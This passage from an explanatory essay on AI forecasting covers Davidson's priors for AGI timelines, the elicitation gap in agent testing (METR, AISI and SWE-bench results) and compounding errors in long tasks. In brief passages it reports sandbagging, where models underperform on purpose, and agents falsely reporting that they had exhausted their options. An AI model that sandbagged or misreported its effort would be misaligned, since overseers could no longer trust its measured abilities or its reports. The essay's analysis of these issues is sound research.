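where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ says how far earlier progress speeds up or slows down later progress. If φ is below 1, as the history of research suggests, then A grows as a fixed power of all the research done so far. Each 1% increase in total research then improves the technology by the same percentage, and Davidson assumed that every such improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

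The number of trials can depend heavily on the unit used to count them. If each calendar year is one trial, three years contain three trials. If each 1% increase in the largest training run is one trial, and the largest run grows tenfold in those three years, they contain about 231 trials, because 1.01^231 is about 10.

The 231 small trials count for less than 231 years of failure, since each has a much smaller chance of success. To compare them, Davidson treated a 4% increase in research as one ordinary year, because research effort in the United States grew by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2014. He estimated from an OpenAI study of image recognition that 1% more research was equivalent to about 5% more computation. An ordinary year is then equivalent to about a 20% increase in computation, and a tenfold increase equals nearly 13 such years. Someone who thinks that computation drives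 progress should therefore count the three years as 13 years of trying.

If the 13 trials fail, they are stronger evidence of difficulty than three failed years would be. But if computation keeps growing as fast, the coming years will also contain far more trials than a count of calendar years would give. The additional future trials had the larger effect on the forecasts for AGI by 2036, so those forecasts rose.

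| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

To get the central figure in the last row, Davidson gave each definition an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to shift weight away from the assumptions that had made AGI by 2020 most likely, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

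His finding about failure is the most relevant to the sceptics' argument. The failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to rule out a probability above 15% that it arrives by 2036, because forecasters who start out very optimistic must lower their estimates after 64 years without success. However, a high first-trial probability combined with a start date of 2000 can still give 25% or more. The failure also does not justify a probability below 5%. People who go lower must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds of years, or have other evidence, such as a low opinion of current systems.

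### Objections and replies

The assumption that every trial has the same chance of success is the easiest to challenge. No workshop in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however long it tried, but by Edison's time several inventors had made bulbs that worked, though poorly. An invention usually has almost no chance at first and becomes more likely as the things it requires become available. In Davidson's basic formula, by contrast, the chance is highest in the first year and falls with every failure.

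Davidson conceded that the assumption is unrealistic but replied that it makes little difference. One can start counting later, from when success became possible. He also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the chance is tiny at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he adjusted these models to give the same chance of success within a century as the simple one, the forecast for 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

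This reply works only for someone who has no idea how many of the achievements are still missing. One of Davidson's own appendices considers a case where we know that three independent achievements remain, and that people have worked on all three without success since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous starting point, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8%, compared with 20% if a single one remains. Assuming a constant chance is therefore a bad simplification for a forecaster who knows something about the state of the field.

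A different complaint is that the choice of first-trial probability is arbitrary. Davidson called his arguments for it "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Reviewers proposed other comparisons, including immortality, turning lead into gold, and flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, but he did not know what values these would give. Raising this probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year forecast from 1.5% to 8.9%, so the formula does not settle disagreements about how hard AGI is. It does separate them from disagreements about what the failures show, which helps because people often argue about both at once.

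The economist Robin Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, observed that readers can take the conclusions of an ideal mathematical paper from its introduction, but have to search the whole of a less ideal paper for its assumptions. Davidson lists the main inputs in his published summary, where he admits that he set the weights by intuition, but his reasons for the inputs are spread across many sections and appendices.

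Another reviewer doubted that a single probability should be the goal. One number can't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from a coin we know nothing about, though the difference may matter when we have to act. Davidson agreed and gave an example in which preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while doing nothing is worth 1 in either case. If one of five equally plausible forecasts has AGI arriving soon, preparing is worth 3/5 on average, so doing nothing looks better. But someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret will prepare, because preparing can turn out at most 1 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 2 worse than preparing. Davidson had left such questions out to begin with the simplest analysis.

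### The estimate from late 2026

The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual figures for researchers and computation, along with the news that AGI did not yet exist. He meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using everything else they knew.

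In 2021 he expected the evidence his model left out to lower the forecast for the next few years, since AI systems were so far from AGI. He calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if the state of the field ruled out AGI before the end of 2025. AGI as he defined it has still not arrived as of December 2026. In the simplest version of the model, which uses calendar years and a p of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% at the end of 2020 to 2.6% now, mainly because fewer years are left.

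So the forecast has fallen over the same years in which agents went from getting lost in a list of campfire songs to finishing a day's programming. The person in isolation has become slightly more doubtful after hearing "not yet" six more times, while everyone else has seen a great deal of evidence that points the other way.

We can add that evidence back with the odds form of Bayes' rule. If agents as good as today's were five times as likely to exist by now in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the forecast rises from 4.6% to 19%. If they were twenty times as likely, it rises to 49%. Nobody has measured this ratio, and people who know the field well disagree about it. But the ratio affects the forecast far more than whether we count 64 failures or 70, and we can't infer it from the number of failures.

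## What a failed test leaves out: the elicitation gap

The dispute of April 2023 depended on how likely a capable model was to fail inside a program like AutoGPT. To find out, researchers have to change what surrounds the model and see how much better it does. They call this work elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it achieves with good elicitation. The larger the gap, the less we can learn about the model from a failed test.

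### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced the same difficulty. When babies drop their favourite toys, it could be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) describes how researchers separated the two explanations. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, so they apparently did know that unsupported objects fall.

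Cognitive scientists call the underlying knowledge competence and the behaviour performance, a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Firestone wants researchers to apply it to machines too. Used carelessly, the distinction could excuse any failure, since one can always imagine some obstacle that hid the ability. Researchers can guard against this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, as in another of Firestone's examples. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps they only lack the right vocal tract. So researchers placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

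Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers who test language models tend to doubt that a success reflects real ability, but take a failure at face value. In one of the paper's examples, Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences that nest one clause inside another, so that a verb has to agree with a subject many words back. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt to match what the people had been given, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human subjects had faced.

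It isn't always obvious what counts as an obstacle. Language models can match people on puzzles in which one string of letters changes and the solver must change another string in the same way. The models did worse when experimenters reshuffled the alphabet, and the experimenters concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Other researchers replied that the reshuffled puzzle requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. It's debatable whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy, but a forecaster can ask the easier question of whether users will let the model run code. If they will, a test without code doesn't measure what the forecaster needs to know.

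### Five ways to get more from a model

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the common techniques that leave the model as it is. With further training added, they fall into five layers:

- the prompt, for instance an instruction to plan before acting, or a few worked examples;
- tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a way to run Python code;
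- the rest of the scaffold, such as its loop and its memory;
- computation at use, which lets the model reason at greater length, take more steps, or make several attempts and keep the best;
- further training, on instructions, on the use of tools or on the kind of task in question.

The layers are hard to compare because they help with different tasks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translated each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Any further training a technique needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey relied on published results rather than new experiments,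 and published techniques are mostly ones that worked, so these multiples probably overstate the gain from an average attempt.

Even one sentence in the prompt can make a large difference. In an experiment from June 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to find out what kind of poem a hidden judge would rate highly, and it could get only a limited number of ratings. The experimenters told the agent that high scores were possible and gave it general advice on how to search. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent tried to finish, a fresh copy took over with its notes. These changes together roughly doubled the score at every limit on ratings. With GPT-5.5 and a low limit, just adding that the task was learnable tripled the score.

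Ordering the agent to work harder was less useful. In 13 of 15 such runs it wrote that it had exhausted its options or could improve no further, and on average more than half of its ratings were still unspent. An agent's own report that it has reached its limit is therefore poor evidence that it has. (The same experimenters tried a manager agent that shared out work among subordinates, and it didn't help.)

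### METR's experiment with GPT-4

The closest thing to a study of why AutoGPT failed is an experiment published in March 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. It measured how much elicitation had improved agents built on GPT-4. All of these agents started from the same base model, which was GPT-4 after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict large amounts of text. Differences between the agents therefore came from what OpenAI or METR had added afterwards.

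METR put together 195 tasks of moderate difficulty in 12 groups. Some involved computers: fixing a faulty server, building a small website to a specification, or copying a simple web game by playing with it. Others asked hard science questions, called for estimates of unknown quantities, or came from GAIA, a test for general assistants whose questions require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit METR meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

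The simplest scaffold was a loop with a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for running Python. In this loop, the agent succeeded on 5% of the tasks with the base model and 30% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That gain was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

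METR then improved the scaffold, giving the agent tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and looking at images. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the most promising one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but with a margin of error of about six points on each figure, the difference was not statistically significant.

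METR also tried an August 2023 release of AutoGPT, modified to run on METR's system. It did noticeably worse than the simple loop with the same model, as did an agent built with LangChain, a popular toolkit. METR concluded that a slightly different prompt or scaffold can easily make an agent worse by accident.

AutoGPT therefore understated what GPT-4 could do. In the earlier illustration, a capable model had a 0.2 chance of failing inside AutoGPT, which looks too low after METR's result. Anyone who said in April 2023 that AutoGPT was a poor example to judge from was right, at least about GPT-4.

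But better scaffolds would not have been enough. After "nontrivial effort", METR's best agent still failed on 62% of tasks that METR had chosen as within reach. Mowshowitz had expected that improving the scaffold would bring large jumps even without a better model, but people with more time, money and skill than most hobbyists gained eight points. The LessWrong sceptic concluded too much from a crude wrapper, but was nearly right about GPT-4.

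Training made the largest difference, which supports those who thought in 2023 that a model trained to act as an agent would do much better. But AutoGPT's users already had much of the 25-point gain, because the GPT-4 they paid for had been trained beyond the base model to follow instructions. It had not been trained extensively on long tasks. METR could not add that training, because OpenAI let outside customers train GPT-4 only on examples of good output. They could not use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and actions that lead to reward become more likely. The 38% is a fair estimate of what outsiders could get from GPT-4 at the time, and OpenAI could perhaps have got more.

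METR described other weaknesses in the figures. For some groups of tasks, it had checked that an agent running on a newer GPT-4 could solve at least one, and this selection may exaggerate the differences between agents. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% is probably too low. But it also left out several obvious techniques that might have raised scores, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

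### Scaffolds and later models

In other measurements from the same period, the choice of scaffold appears to matter far more. SWE-bench is a set of real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code to fix the problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of these tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The lower score came from an early program that looked up relevant files for the model, and the higher from CodeR, one of the best scaffolds on the public ranking.

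Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, shows a similar spread. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave it a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had checked. The best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. Such scaffolds typically spent more computation and contained advice written for this benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. That makes the higher figure a less obvious measure of general ability. The people who wrote the prompts had done some of the thinking about how to fix a bug, and nobody supplies that for a task no one has studied. (Pimpale and colleagues kept the two levels apart in their forecasts for the same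 reason.)

The choice of scaffold makes much less difference to later models' scores on this benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, lists scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 from 73.2% to 77.6% across three of them. One of the three, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and had reached 65% by July 2025, according to SWE-bench. A loop as short as BabyAGI's can fix most of these bugs when it calls a better model, which is good evidence that simple loops did not cause the 2023 agents' failures.

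Some of the narrowing may come from the benchmark. Scores near the top have less room to differ. OpenAI also warned in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the tasks increasingly appear in models' training data, and a model that has seen the answer needs little help from its scaffold.

METR's own tasks avoid some of this. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Critics suspected that METR's plain scaffolds held the models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their commercial coding agents. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested both products. METR resampled its results many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of these samples,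 about as often as it lost, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The products may be at a disadvantage when they run alone, since people usually work alongside them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

A comparison on GAIA suggests that scaffolds still matter. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) observes that researchers routinely report gains over a bare model but rarely work out how much of a gain comes from the scaffold. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the scaffold's effect for five models and three scaffolds: a simple loop, one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that writes a complete plan before carrying it out. Each combination had three attempts at 139 questions on two levels of difficulty. On the harder level, Claude Opus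 4.7 answered 56% correctly with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

Two problems make this figure less impressive. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 never finished, mostly because of a software fault that affected Anthropic's models when they fetched web pages. The gap is 28 points if the runs with this fault are left out, and 14 if they are counted as wrong answers. Leaving them out may also remove harder questions, so the true gap is probably somewhere in between. The simple loop also had a full browser instead of the web search that the other two scaffolds shared, and it had no text editor. Opus did about equally well with the two scaffolds that had the same tools, so much of its gap may be due to the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, though people would turn it on for hard questions.

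Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held for Anthropic's three models on the easier level, where the gaps between scaffolds were 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest model to strongest, excluding faulty runs. On the harder level the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, compared with only 6 for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the gap doesn't reliably shrink as models improve, and researchers can't apply a correction from one company's model to another's.

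The results fit together if scaffolds matter a great deal up to some point and little beyond it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes this as a hypothesis. Without a loop, a tool or a memory, an agent can't work at all. A few basic parts then raise its success rate quickly, and further work mostly makes it safer or more pleasant to use. A better scaffold would greatly help GPT-4 with a program that only looks up files, but would add little to Opus 4.5 in any decent coding agent. The point where the gains level off depends on the task, and it may come later for browsing the web than for fixing bugs. Epoch AI says the scaffold affects SWE-bench Verified scores as much as the model's raw ability does. That was a fair description of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it now seems to overstate the scaffold's effect for the strongest coding models.

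### The cost of stopping early

Computation has become more important to agents' performance as scaffolds have become less important. Testers usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), AISI raised that limit step by step. On its hacking tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. (AISI requires success 80% of the time here, a stricter standard than METR's 50%.) One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

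The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones forecasters of agents most want to know about.

By this standard, AutoGPT's users were hardly testing long tasks. Even a 50-step run that filled GPT-4's context window at every step used only 400,000 tokens, and most people stopped well before that. More tokens would probably not have helped, because the success rate of METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000. AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. Given more time, GPT-4 tended to get stuck repeating itself, whereas the models of 2026 can often find and fix their mistakes.

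Extra tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work by running code or trying an attack, and little where feedback is weak or missing.

### When a failure does set a limit

If an agent completes a task without cheating or having already seen the answer, the model can do at least that much. But a failure shows a limit on the model's ability only if the testers had a good chance of bringing that ability out. METR has published guidelines for judging this, which sort failures by how easy they would be to fix.

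Spurious failures have a simple fix that would work for nearly any task, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, the model refuses on principle, or it waits for a human who isn't there. METR advises testers to fix these and run the task again, or to count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a technical idea, forgets its goal or can't use information from earlier in the run. Testers should try to fix these on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave them uncorrected in the final test. Trade-offs, where a fix for one task would do harm on another, fall between the two. For example, checking every step helps an agent catch its errors but may use up its tokens.

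METR suggests identifying spurious failures by asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the failure, and whether it keeps recurring in the same direction. A reader of AutoGPT's logs could have asked both questions in April 2023. Restarting a finished list of songs meets both criteria, so it looks spurious. The faulty privacy policy may have been a trade-off, if the instruction got lost in the handover between agents. But drifting from goal to goal, which Borretti described, is on METR's list of real failures. The logs contained both real and spurious failures, so people on each side of the argument could quote the ones that supported their view.

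METR also treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning that something is wrong with the elicitation. An agent that couldn't stop after five campfire songs should have led observers to suspect the scaffold before drawing conclusions about language models. METR calls its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects. Even a real failure shows a limit only of the model tested. Forgetting the goal was a limit of GPT-4, for example, but later models do it far less.

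Some failures come from details of the scaffold that are almost impossible to detect from the score. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads the records of another agent's runs and rewrites the other agent's scaffold. On SWE-bench, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty, so the scoring program never received the bug fixes they had written. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two percentage points.

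In other cases the test is at fault. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and discarded 68% of the tasks because of the problems they flagged. To pass one task, the agent had to produce a warning message with exact wording that the task description never mentioned. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original tasks to 33.2% on the checked ones. The checked set is somewhat easier, but the score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. Elicitation can't close this kind of gap, because a perfect programmer would have failed too.

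A failure starts to show the limit of what a model can do when the test is sound, the obvious faults are gone, the score has stopped rising with more computation, and training on similar tasks has stopped helping. The evidence is much stronger if a second team, working independently, has tried to beat the result and failed. A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training on similar tasks should usually expose this, provided that the trainers can recognise good work and the model doesn't underperform only on the test.

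Even a limit established with all this care applies only to the model in question, used with the methods known at the time.

### The overhang argument

Some people argue more broadly from the elicitation gap that existing models have a large and growing "overhang" of abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. Most of what people now know about GPT-3, they point out, was unknown when OpenAI released it. Companies train the next model before they have explored the last one, so they expect that in three years people will know how to get more out of today's models, as has happened with the models of three years ago. Nobody can name the hidden abilities, but they don't see this as an objection, because nobody could have named the earlier ones in advance either. If they are right, a failure today is weak evidence even about today's models, and rules that apply once a model shows a dangerous ability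 may come too late.

Sceptics of the overhang reply that companies now spend huge sums on reinforcement learning, which draws out much of what a model can do on the tasks it trains for. Models' failures on unfamiliar code seem to them to come from shallow thinking, which no scaffold will fix. They also note that the best prompts often contain a lot of human thought about the particular task, and that the model deserves only part of the credit if an expert has to work out the method and write it down.

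One could test the argument by taking the best model of 18 months ago, applying everything people have learned since, and seeing whether it reaches today's level. Coding scores suggest it would fall short. In August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best open scaffold OpenAI tried. Less than a year later, a newer model solved 65% with a scaffold of a hundred lines of Python, so most of the improvement can't have come from the scaffold.

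Yet AISI's results show that something like an overhang does exist. A rise from 2 hours to 14 with no change to the model means that a great deal of ability was hidden, though mainly because it is expensive to use. As tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to pay for it. The argument is also stronger for work whose quality is hard to check, since companies have trained their models less on it. In the poem experiment, for example, a few sentences and a change of scaffold doubled the score. A cautious guess is that, with enough elicitation, a model could do such work as well as it already does tasks that are easy to check.

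### How far to widen an estimate

A forecaster who hears that an agent has failed should first ask how likely the test was to bring out the ability. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that a model can do some task under good conditions. Somebody spends an afternoon trying to get the model to do it with a borrowed scaffold. Such an attempt would succeed 30% of the time if the model has the ability, and 2% of the time by fluke if it doesn't, so a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 42%. Then a skilled team spends a month on the same model, with good tools, a large budget and practice tasks, and fails too. If the team had a 90% chance of success given the ability, even after the first failure, the probability falls to 7%. A headline would describe both failures the same way, but the second should count for much more.

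Where a test gives a score, the usual margin of error covers only luck in the choice of tasks and runs. Poor elicitation pushes scores in one direction, so the estimate should widen upwards. These comparisons give an idea of how far:

| Model and test | Weaker elicitation | Stronger elicitation | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mixed agent tasks | 5% | 30% | Further training | METR |
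| GPT-4, mixed agent tasks | 30% | 38% | Tools, prompts, choice among actions | METR |
| GPT-4, easier SWE-bench tasks | 2.7% | 28.3% | Scaffold | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | Scaffold, prompts, computation | Pimpale and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 73.2% | 77.6% | Scaffold (and partly model version) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
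| Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA questions | 56% | 84% | Scaffold and tools | Starace |
| Best models, hacking tasks | 2 hours | 14 hours | Twenty times the tokens | AISI |

If a test was careless, a true score 25 or 30 points higher than the measured one would not be surprising. If it was competent, 5 or 10 points is a more sensible allowance, unless the agent ran out of tokens. These rows come from published comparisons, and people are more likely to publish large gaps than small ones, so the rows are a better guide to what can happen than to the average gap.

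Converting the gap into time helps with forecasting dates. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. A tester with the small budget therefore sees roughly the level that a tester with the larger budget could have seen a year earlier. The coding scores show a similar lag. A heavily elicited Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 62.2% in 2024, and by July 2025 a newer model with a minimal scaffold reached 65%. AISI has suggested using elicitation as a cheap preview of what later models will do, though two examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

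The gains that Davidson, Denain and colleagues found, measured as multiples of training computation, would justify a longer shift. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals 21 months of progress and a twentyfold gain equals 39. Applying the larger figure to AutoGPT would have put a well-elicited GPT-4 on a par with the agents of mid-2026, which is plainly wrong. AutoGPT's GPT-4 already had further training, a loop and tools, so a forecaster who added the full value of these techniques would have counted them twice.

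In April 2023, it would have been reasonable to assume that a less clumsy program than AutoGPT could improve GPT-4's performance by about as much as a year of AI progress would. With that improvement, GPT-4 could be expected to give useful help with short, well-defined tasks, but it would have needed a far larger one to do a day's programming.

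## Why steady progress can look like repeated failure

A day's programming takes hundreds of steps, and one bad mistake can spoil the day's work, so an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail nearly every long task.

### How errors compound

Suppose each step carries the same small chance, e, of a mistake that ruins the task, and that the mistakes are independent, so one does not make the next more likely. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − e and through two with probability (1 − e)², so

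chance of completing n steps = (1 − e)^n.

Setting this to 1/2 gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time, which is about 0.69/e steps when e is small (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
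| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Somebody watching single steps would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but it makes the agent's tasks ten times longer.

Suppose an agent starts out getting one step in five wrong, its makers halve the error rate every year, and a tester gives it the same 100-step task ten times a year. Its chance of success is practically zero in the first two years and 0.6% in the third, so the tester will most likely record thirty failures in a row. In the next three years the chance is 8%, 28% and 53%. To the tester, this would look like three years without progress followed by a sudden breakthrough, even though the error rate halved every year.

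Laplace's rule would have lowered the forecast after each of the thirty failures, even though the real chance of success was rising. A forecaster would have ignored the failures if they had known the error rate, but they could not have worked out that rate from the failures alone.

The same formula explains why demonstrations mislead enthusiasts. At 95% reliability per step, an agent will complete a ten-step demonstration more often than not. People who have just watched it succeed may expect it to manage a hundred steps as well, though it will almost never do so.

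### LeCun's argument

In talks in the spring of 2023, while people were trying out AutoGPT, Yann LeCun used this formula to argue that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In his version, e is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the number of tokens. The chance of a correct answer then shrinks exponentially with its length, and LeCun held that only a major redesign could fix this. He was talking about text, but the argument also applies to agents if we replace tokens with steps.

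The arithmetic is right, so any mistake must be in the premises. The first premise, that every token carries some risk of a fatal error, is true of only some tokens. A programmer can write the same function in thousands of acceptable ways, and most word choices do no harm. If only a few decisions in a long answer can ruin it, n is far smaller than the number of tokens.

LeCun also assumed that an answer can't be corrected once it has gone wrong. This is the weakest premise for agents, because they see the results of their actions. A coding agent that makes a mistake can run the program, read the error message and change the code. Suppose it makes a serious mistake at 5% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of them. Its rate of unrepaired mistakes is then 0.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 61% instead of 0.6%. The agents of 2026 must be correcting mistakes in some such way, because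 by AISI's figures an hour-long task takes them millions of tokens. If any wrong token were fatal, a 50% chance of getting through a million tokens would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million.

In 2023 this reply was much weaker, because GPT-4 tended to get stuck instead of fixing its mistakes. LeCun's premise fairly described the agents people could try at the time.

The argument also assumes that e can't fall far enough. The formula gives no reason to think so, and it shows how much longer the tasks become if e does fall. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why the length of task an agent can complete rises exponentially over time. Error rates typically fall as a power of the computation used in training, and that computation has grown exponentially, so error rates fall exponentially over time. Task length is roughly proportional to 1/e, so it grows as they fall.

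LeCun's argument still holds for any single agent, which will almost always fail on tasks beyond some length, given whatever error rate remains after its repairs. But he presented this as a limit on the method, which would follow only if the error rate had stopped falling.

The remaining premise, that errors are independent, can fail in either direction. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model looked up the numbers for a few words and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when a smaller model was already almost perfect on a single turn. But the models also became less accurate as the task went on. Their own earlier errors were partly responsible,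 since the models made more mistakes after the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of past turns. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

One error can make later errors more likely, but agents can also correct their errors. LeCun's simple formula accounts for neither effect, so long tasks may be harder or easier than it predicts, depending on which effect is larger. Which one is larger has changed from one generation of models to the next.

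### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord looked for the same pattern in METR's measurements. Nobody can count the steps in a real task in a way that suits every agent, so Ord replaced them with the minutes a skilled person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes. Statisticians call this chance a hazard. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life like a radioactive atom's, and

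chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long.

Under the model, high reliability looks very far away. An agent with a half-life of eight hours would succeed on half of eight-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take about two and a half hours, and 99% of tasks that take seven minutes. To do eight-hour tasks with 99% reliability, it would need a half-life 69 times as long, or about six more doublings. A user who needs that reliability could therefore keep calling the agent a failure while its half-life grew from a day's work to several months' work.

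METR's data roughly fitted a constant hazard rate. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long as those on which they succeeded half the time, while a constant hazard rate predicts about a third. Compared with that prediction, success falls off a little earlier on short tasks and a little more slowly on long ones.

Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard, the chance of failing at each moment, changes during a task. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up his hypothesis in 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the hazard declines during a task. On that reading, an agent that gets through the first hour has probably understood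 the problem and is less likely to fail from then on.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such a curve doesn't determine how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest, and the hazard stays constant during each task. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 72% of the time on average, so the first hour removes 28% of the successes. Going from seven to eight hours removes only 7%, because by then nearly all the remaining successes come from tasks with the ten-hour half-life. The average hazard therefore falls even though the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

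Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about why an agent fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has an even chance of completing tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a fair coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from something about the particular task, such as a technique it did not know, rather than from an unlucky slip.

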